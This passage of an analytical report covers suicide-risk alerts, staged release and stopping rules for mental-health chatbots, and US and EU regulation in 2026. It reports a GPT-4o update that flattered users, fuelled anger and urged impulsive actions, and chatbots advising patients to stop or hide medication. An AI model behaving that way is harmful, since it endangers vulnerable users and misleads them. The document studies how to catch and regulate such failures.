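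The first part of their argument is well supported. Saltz and Leibowicz also heard from people who hide suicidal thoughts to avoid being sent to hospital. Even specialists find it very difficult to predict who will die. They quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide within a couple of years. Spread evenly over two years, that is about one in 20,000 high-risk people on any given night. Even if the risk were 100 times higher on the night someone discloses a plan, police would visit about 200 people for each one who would otherwise have died that night.

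The argument about liability is weaker. A company that fears lawsuits might push crisis lines too often, but it also has a reason to act when its own systems flag a user at risk, which OpenAI allegedly failed to do in the Raine case. A broad liability shield would remove both incentives. Many replies in the Scale AI test offered no crisis resource, although the test did not measure how often chatbots push crisis lines on people who don't need them. Courts could treat encouraging a suicide differently from failing to prevent one, which would reduce the pressure to interrupt every sad conversation.

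Miers and Yeh also speak well of a system in which AI flags risk and trained people offer support. Their disagreement with the other side is therefore mostly about compulsion, and the right threshold depends on what happens once someone crosses it. Suppose that 1,000 people a month tell a chatbot about serious suicidal thoughts, and talking to it prevents 20 suicide attempts. The company then introduces alerts, which reach 60% of those who still disclose. For every 100 people reached, a call from a friend prevents 5 more attempts and a police visit prevents 1 more:

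| Users who stop disclosing | Attempts prevented with alerts to friends | Attempts prevented with police visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 26 |
| 10% | 45 | 23 |
| 30% | 35 | 18 |
| 60% | 20 | 10 |

Without any alerts the total is 20. Alerts to friends would therefore do more good than harm unless more than 60% of users went silent. For police visits, that threshold is about 23%. The numbers are invented and leave out harm to people flagged by mistake. The calculation also depends on the assumption that talking to the chatbot helps. If it prevents no attempts, silence does no harm in this calculation and the argument against alerts largely fails.

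This supports a low threshold for asking a direct question or showing a crisis line, a higher one for alerting a friend the user chose, and a very high one for sending police against the user's wishes. Prior consent matters because users who chose a contact have less reason to feel betrayed by an alert.

OpenAI could test whether alerts discourage people from discussing suicidal thoughts. It could offer Trusted Contact prominently to a random half of its users, with a clear explanation of how alerts work, then compare how often each half discusses suicidal thoughts over the next six months. A sharp fall in the group that got the offer would give Miers and Yeh's concern much stronger support. The company would also need to ask users about suicidal thoughts in a survey outside ChatGPT, because a fall in disclosures could also mean that people felt better.

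### After the first alert

An alert usually happens once, but the relationship with the chatbot continues. Ruth's sister may come over the night of the alert and go home the next day, and Ruth may talk to the chatbot again that evening.

To follow up, the assistant needs a record of the alert, what Ruth agreed to do and who was supposed to help. The next time she writes, it should ask whether she spoke to her sister and how she is feeling. If she didn't reach anyone, it should help her try again or suggest someone else. If the alert was a mistake, the assistant should explain what triggered it and let her correct the record, or she may learn to avoid certain words.

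The record also affects how to respond to the next warning. Saltz and Leibowicz describe past suicide attempts and self-harm as the strongest predictors of suicide, so a new warning from someone with that history deserves a faster response. But a contact who gets five alerts in a month may stop reacting to them. By then the user probably needs a clinician, not another alert to the same contact.

Somebody also has to find out whether help arrived. OpenAI describes an alert that goes to the contact but no way for the contact to report back. If the contact could reply with something like "I'm with her" or "I can't reach her", reviewers would know whether to try another way to get help to the user. The user should know in advance that the contact can reply, since the replies give the company more information about what happens offline.

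A safety plan would give the follow-up some structure. The user and a helper write down the user's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the home safer. A clinician should help write the plan for anyone at high risk. Saltz and Leibowicz note that telling someone to call a crisis line is not a safety plan. A chatbot could store the plan and bring it up when a warning sign returns.

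Evidence from hospitals suggests that this can work. In 2018, Stanley and colleagues reported on 1,640 suicidal patients in emergency departments for US veterans. Of those who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls, 3.0% showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The researchers compared hospitals instead of randomising patients, so other differences may explain part of the result. Trained staff made the calls, and a message from a chatbot might do much less.

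Such calls would take more time than the review. In the earlier example, the second filter left 1,283 real cases per million conversations, and reading everything it kept took about 150 hours. Two 15-minute calls to each of those 1,283 people would take about 640 hours, plus time for calls that nobody answers. The provider of a purpose-built system could include the calls in the cost of treatment. The provider of a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users would need health services with enough staff to accept the referrals and take over.

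## Conditions for release, model changes and incident reporting

A service should admit only as many people as its staff can follow up. Before release, a developer or health service has to decide who may use the chatbot, how fast to admit more people, what evidence would justify each expansion and what would halt expansion. It should write these decisions down before anyone signs up, because a bad month is easier to dismiss as bad luck once the product is popular.

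### Expanding in stages

For psychiatry, Garcia and colleagues propose a staged system called Dynamic Contextual Certification. It would certify a chatbot as safe only for a particular use, patient group and kind of supervision.

| Phase | Who uses the chatbot | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | For example, people with mild depression or anxiety, under close clinical supervision | Find out where it helps and where its replies start to conflict with treatment |
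| Targeted expansion | Neighbouring groups, such as people with both depression and anxiety | Test whether the earlier results carry over |
| Conditional general use | Wider clinical or public use, but only in combinations already tested | Keep records that let auditors reconstruct a failure |
| Continuous monitoring | Everyone admitted so far | Re-evaluate after a substantial model update or a new use, and withdraw certification if necessary |

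Good results in mild anxiety would not be enough to approve a system for use in psychosis. Regulators similarly approve drugs for specific illnesses, and can withdraw approval for one illness if later trials reveal harm.

The proposal does not set the size of each phase, but the rule of three offers a way to choose it. If n users have had no severe failure, the true rate could still be about 3/n. If the service then grows to k times as many users over a period of the same length, the expected number of people affected could be as high as:

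(3/n) × (k × n) = 3k

A tenfold expansion therefore risks up to 30 people and a doubling up to 6, whatever the starting size. Growing from 300 users to a million takes about twelve doublings or four tenfold steps, which is three years or one year at three months a step. On the slower schedule, people the chatbot would have helped wait longer for it. Doubling makes most sense when failures are hard to notice or impossible to reverse.

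The length of use matters as much as the number of users. Three thousand people who use a chatbot for a week provide 58 person-years of use, while 300 people who use it for a year provide 300. Only the second group uses it for long enough that drift over several months could be detected.

Patients' conditions can change after admission, so the service should repeat its admission questions regularly. Turning people away has its own risk, because someone with bipolar disorder who is refused a supervised chatbot may use an unsupervised one.

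Garcia and colleagues consider the objection that such caution delays help for many people to protect a few. They reply that about 23% of Americans had a mental illness in 2022, but accept that many of these people would not interpret replies in unusual ways. A stronger reply is that a staged release lets people at low risk start early. The delay then falls mainly on people with severe illness, who may need the help most.

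The system suits a purpose-built chatbot in a clinic much better than a general-purpose assistant. The assistant's maker can't choose users in the same way, but it can introduce new models and memory features gradually.

### A stopping rule

Suppose that a service has 10,000 users, and that records of similar patients lead it to expect two hospital admissions for self-harm a month. If the admissions are independent, the chance of exactly k in a month when m are expected is:

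P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

With m = 2, seven or more admissions would happen by chance only 0.45% of the time, so the service could decide in advance to stop expanding if admissions reach seven.

A lower limit would catch problems sooner, but false alarms accumulate when the service checks every month:

| Stop at | False alarm in one month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of stopping in a given month if the real rate doubles |
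|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 48% | 37% |
| 7 or more | 0.45% | 5.3% | 11% |

A harmless chatbot has an almost even chance of triggering the rule within a year if the limit is five. If the limit is seven, the service would take nine months on average to notice a doubling, and about 18 extra people would have gone to hospital by then.

Adding several months together makes a sustained increase easier to detect. Over six months the service expects 12 admissions, and 22 or more would occur by chance 0.6% of the time. If the rate had doubled, the total would reach at least 22 about 69% of the time. A service could use the monthly limit to detect sudden problems and the six-month total to detect slower ones, though each extra rule brings more false alarms.

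The expected number can also be wrong. If the normal figure is really three a month, a harmless chatbot has a 34% chance of reaching seven in at least one month of the year. A chatbot whose users are unusually sick could therefore look dangerous even if it is harmless.

Under-reporting has the opposite effect. Suppose a chatbot triples admissions from two a month to six. If the service hears about every admission, it has a 39% chance of reaching its stopping threshold of seven in a given month. If it hears about only half, it receives three reports on average and the chance drops to 3.4%. A service that knew it was missing half would normally expect one report a month and could lower its threshold to five, but the chance would still be only 18%. In practice, it would not know what share it was missing, and news coverage of one death could change that share.

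When the limit is reached, the service should stop accepting new users but continue for existing ones. Clinicians then need to read the seven histories, since some of the hospital admissions may have as little to do with the chatbot as Ruth's broken hip. If a transcript shows the chatbot advising a patient to hide a medication change from her doctor, the service should stop expanding at once, whether or not the limit has been reached, because the statistical rule is meant for harms that no single transcript reveals.

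### Each update starts a new count

A clean safety record applies only to the version of the model that was tested. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

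The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did so.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good test results and user response, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block a release over such behaviour even when the user tests look good.

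The trial with a small group was already a form of staged release. It failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like being agreed with. A short test would also miss harms that take weeks to develop. Releasing an update slowly therefore protects users only if the developer looks for the right problems and waits long enough for them to appear.

A slow release at least limits how many people are exposed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. If 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated that October, that would be about 750,000 people in the week of the update. A release to 1% of users would have reached about 7,500 of them. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how many people the update harmed.

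OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. A 12-week trial like the one of Kai would outlast the average version. Developers can't repeat a large trial that often, but they can release each update to a random half of users first and compare serious events between the two halves. News coverage, seasonal changes and under-reporting should affect both halves about equally.

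However, the comparison needs more events to be convincing. If seven occur with the new version and two with the old, the probability that at least seven of the nine would occur with the new version by chance is 46/512, or 9%. That is twenty times the 0.45% in the earlier example, which treated two as a known average, because the old version's two events are now a count that is itself subject to chance.

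Many care products depend on another company's model. *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that this company may update its model after the product's release. The charity behind Tessa said it had no warning when its supplier changed the software. Before admitting patients, a health service should insist on a fixed version of the model or enough notice to test a new one.

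### Who reports harm, and to whom

Drug regulators collect reports of possible harm before anyone has proved that a drug caused it. In the United States, a drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning about an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

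Makers of medical devices usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. If Ruth's assistant were a regulated device, its maker might have to report the soup recipe under this rule, even though her daughter intervened in time.

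| | Who reports | To whom | Number of people exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, US | Companies must; doctors and patients may | FDA | Estimated separately from sales or prescriptions |
| Medical devices, US | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must; others may | FDA, and in some cases the manufacturer | Often uncertain |
| Companion chatbots, California | Operators must count crisis notices from 2027; the public may report incidents | A state suicide prevention office; the operator; the Attorney General from 2028 | No duty to publish it |

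Even the older reporting systems miss most events. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. Reporting may be worse for chatbots, because a family may not know that a relative used one. In digital mental health, Hall and colleagues report that adverse events have been poorly recorded both in trials and after release. They cite a proposal to use the harms seen in trials to decide what to monitor later.

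Chatbot companies could measure incident rates better than drug companies, which know how many pills they sold but not who took them. A chatbot company can count the users and sessions on each version of its model. An incident report is very hard to interpret without the number of users, because seven deaths among 100,000 users would be a rate 5,000 times higher than seven among 500 million.

California is the first test of official reporting for companion chatbots. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may contain nothing else, so it won't show how many people used the chatbot, how many needed help or what happened to them.

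An operator that reports 500,000 referrals might have more users in danger than one that reports 50,000, but it might also have more users overall, use a more sensitive classifier or show the same person a notice every evening. An operator could also lower its total by missing more cases. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits and counts of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. Those two counts would have been more useful, although they too lacked a total number of users to compare them with.

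### State laws in December 2026

Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. It exempts systems used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The definition probably covers ChatGPT, which people use for much more than work. A company might dispute this, because an analysis for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with companions like Replika.

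In September 2026 California added much more detailed rules to protect children. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that lawmakers named the new act Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and that OpenAI supported it. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator that admits children to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take reasonable measures against any it finds. If a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide, the operator must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

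By default, the act also limits a child's use of an operator's companion chatbots to one hour per session and two hours a day. Memory of past conversations is off by default, but 16- and 17-year-olds may have it if the operator has effective controls to keep its safety measures from degrading. Those controls can include limiting long conversations or preventing memory from reinforcing earlier talk about risky topics. This condition comes closer to a rule against drift than anything in California's law for adults. The act does not count information needed for the child's safety as memory, so a chatbot could still keep a note of a past suicide attempt.

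The act is weakest on model changes. It covers updates that "materially" change how a chatbot works or performs, but the operator makes the first decision about which updates do. The act requires an independent audit before the release of a modified version only if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. OpenAI had expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, and its tests had looked good. If the act had applied then, the update might have gone out without an audit.

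Most of the new duties begin in July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), and the first audits are due by January 2029. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. The act also deletes SB 243's separate duties towards users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The act takes effect in January 2027, so its text appears to leave a six-month gap in which neither those duties nor most of their replacements apply.

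New York's AI companion law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), operators' main duty is to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

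AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes systems that lack any of these features, as well as those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. This creates an awkward incentive, because a cautious company could avoid the law by ensuring that its assistant never asks unprompted questions about emotions. If Ruth's assistant asked her the next evening how she was feeling, it would move closer to the legal definition of a companion.

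Illinois instead restricts who may provide therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* aims to ensure that licensed, certified or otherwise qualified professionals deliver it. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), the act bans the use of AI for therapeutic decisions but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supplementary support. levon003 points out in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025) that peer support and religious counselling are exempt. The ban most affects purpose-built systems presented as therapy. A general-purpose assistant that isn't presented that way is probably less restricted, even if people use it in the same way.

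### Medical-device rules

In the United States, the EU and Britain, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker intends or claims for it, such as treating depression. Using ChatGPT as a therapist does not make it a medical device.

On 6 November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that the agency named missed suicidal thoughts, misread medical symptoms and unhealthy attachment among the hazards. The committee debated which products need authorisation, what clinical evidence makers should provide and how they should monitor software that changes after release.

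The FDA (2026) followed this in August with a discussion paper on generative AI in all types of medical devices. The paper is not guidance and creates no duties, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In it, the FDA suggests assessing a device somewhat as medical schools assess trainee doctors, with standard tests followed by confirmation in clinical practice. The agency also says makers might need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

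Some of the FDA's other ideas matter even more for care relationships. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes plans to judge risk over realistic conversations as well as single answers. The agency also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes advice less directive. Wan was reportedly told occasionally to talk to her doctor, but she was also given a plan for stopping her medication.

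The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for failures too rare for trials to detect, but it works only if most serious events are reported.

Comments on the paper closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the director of the agency's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance. For *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) checked the FDA's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices in late September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen writes for a company that has its own app, but anyone can check the list.

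The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 places software that informs treatment decisions in at least the second-lowest of its main risk classes, so an outside body must review it before sale. Manufacturers must monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Great Britain still classifies software under older rules that let manufacturers certify many products themselves, but since June 2025 its monitoring and reporting duties have resembled the EU's.

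The rules therefore divide up as follows:

| Rules | Crisis messages | Monitoring over time | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Procedure and referral | Yearly count of referrals from July 2027 | Systems used only for business, productivity and similar purposes |
| California, Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Referral, plus notice to a parent or a direct crisis connection | Limits on time and memory; risk assessments and audits | Adults, in most cases; smaller companies are exempt from audits until 2032 |
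| New York | Detection and referral | Reminders that the system is not human, but no safety monitoring | Systems without all three features, or marketed mainly for work |
| Device rules in the US, EU and Britain | No general crisis-line rule for chatbots | Incident reports, and in the EU and Britain a general duty to monitor devices in use | Products with no medical purpose |

Almost none of these requirements cover Martin, who is 44 and has never mentioned suicide. His assistant has no medical purpose, and the rules on crisis messages do not cover his growing belief that his colleagues are reading his email. The requirements cover Ruth's heart failure no better. Most informal care takes place on general-purpose assistants, but the strictest monitoring applies to purpose-built systems whose makers seek approval.

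### Lighter or stricter rules?

Companies that sell chatbots nationwide already face different definitions in each of these states. In a March 2026 policy framework, the White House favored light regulation and asked Congress to override many state AI laws. An analysis for the California State Assembly reports industry complaints that Adam's Law is too prescriptive, overlaps with SB 243 and costs startups too much. Governor Newsom rejected a stricter bill in 2025, arguing in a message quoted by the California Legislature that the state should not effectively ban the technology for young people.

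Miers and Yeh also argue that liability discourages companies from investing in better detection of suicide risk. They point to social media companies, which responded to regulatory pressure by hiding or banning discussion of suicide and so moved it to places with less oversight. As an alternative to liability, they mention a Pennsylvania proposal to fund AI models that identify suicide risk among veterans.

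Supporters of stricter rules can point to the GPT-4o update, in which a well-resourced company's voluntary checks missed a serious problem. They can also point to Hall and colleagues, who note that most mental health apps in app stores have no scientific involvement, and cite research in which some recommended harmful strategies such as drinking strong alcohol during a bipolar episode. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that a bill closely related to Adam's Law did not go far enough. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law suggests that large companies can accept it, though they may also welcome costs that smaller competitors can't afford.

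The case for lighter rules is strongest against laws that dictate what a chatbot must write, such as a crisis number at every mention of sadness. It is much weaker against a duty to report serious events, because reporting doesn't change what the chatbot writes. A report could include the model version, how long the person had used it and how many others were using it, and the company could preserve the conversation for investigators. A small company with 10,000 users would have few reports to file.

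A serious drawback of mandatory reports is that a company may prefer not to learn about harm if families' lawyers can use the reports in court. Adam's Law partly addresses a similar problem by keeping the full audit reports that the Attorney General obtains confidential, while requiring companies to publish summaries. Lawmakers could treat incident reports the same way and also require independent audits of randomly chosen conversations, which would make it harder for a company to keep its incident count low by not looking for harm.
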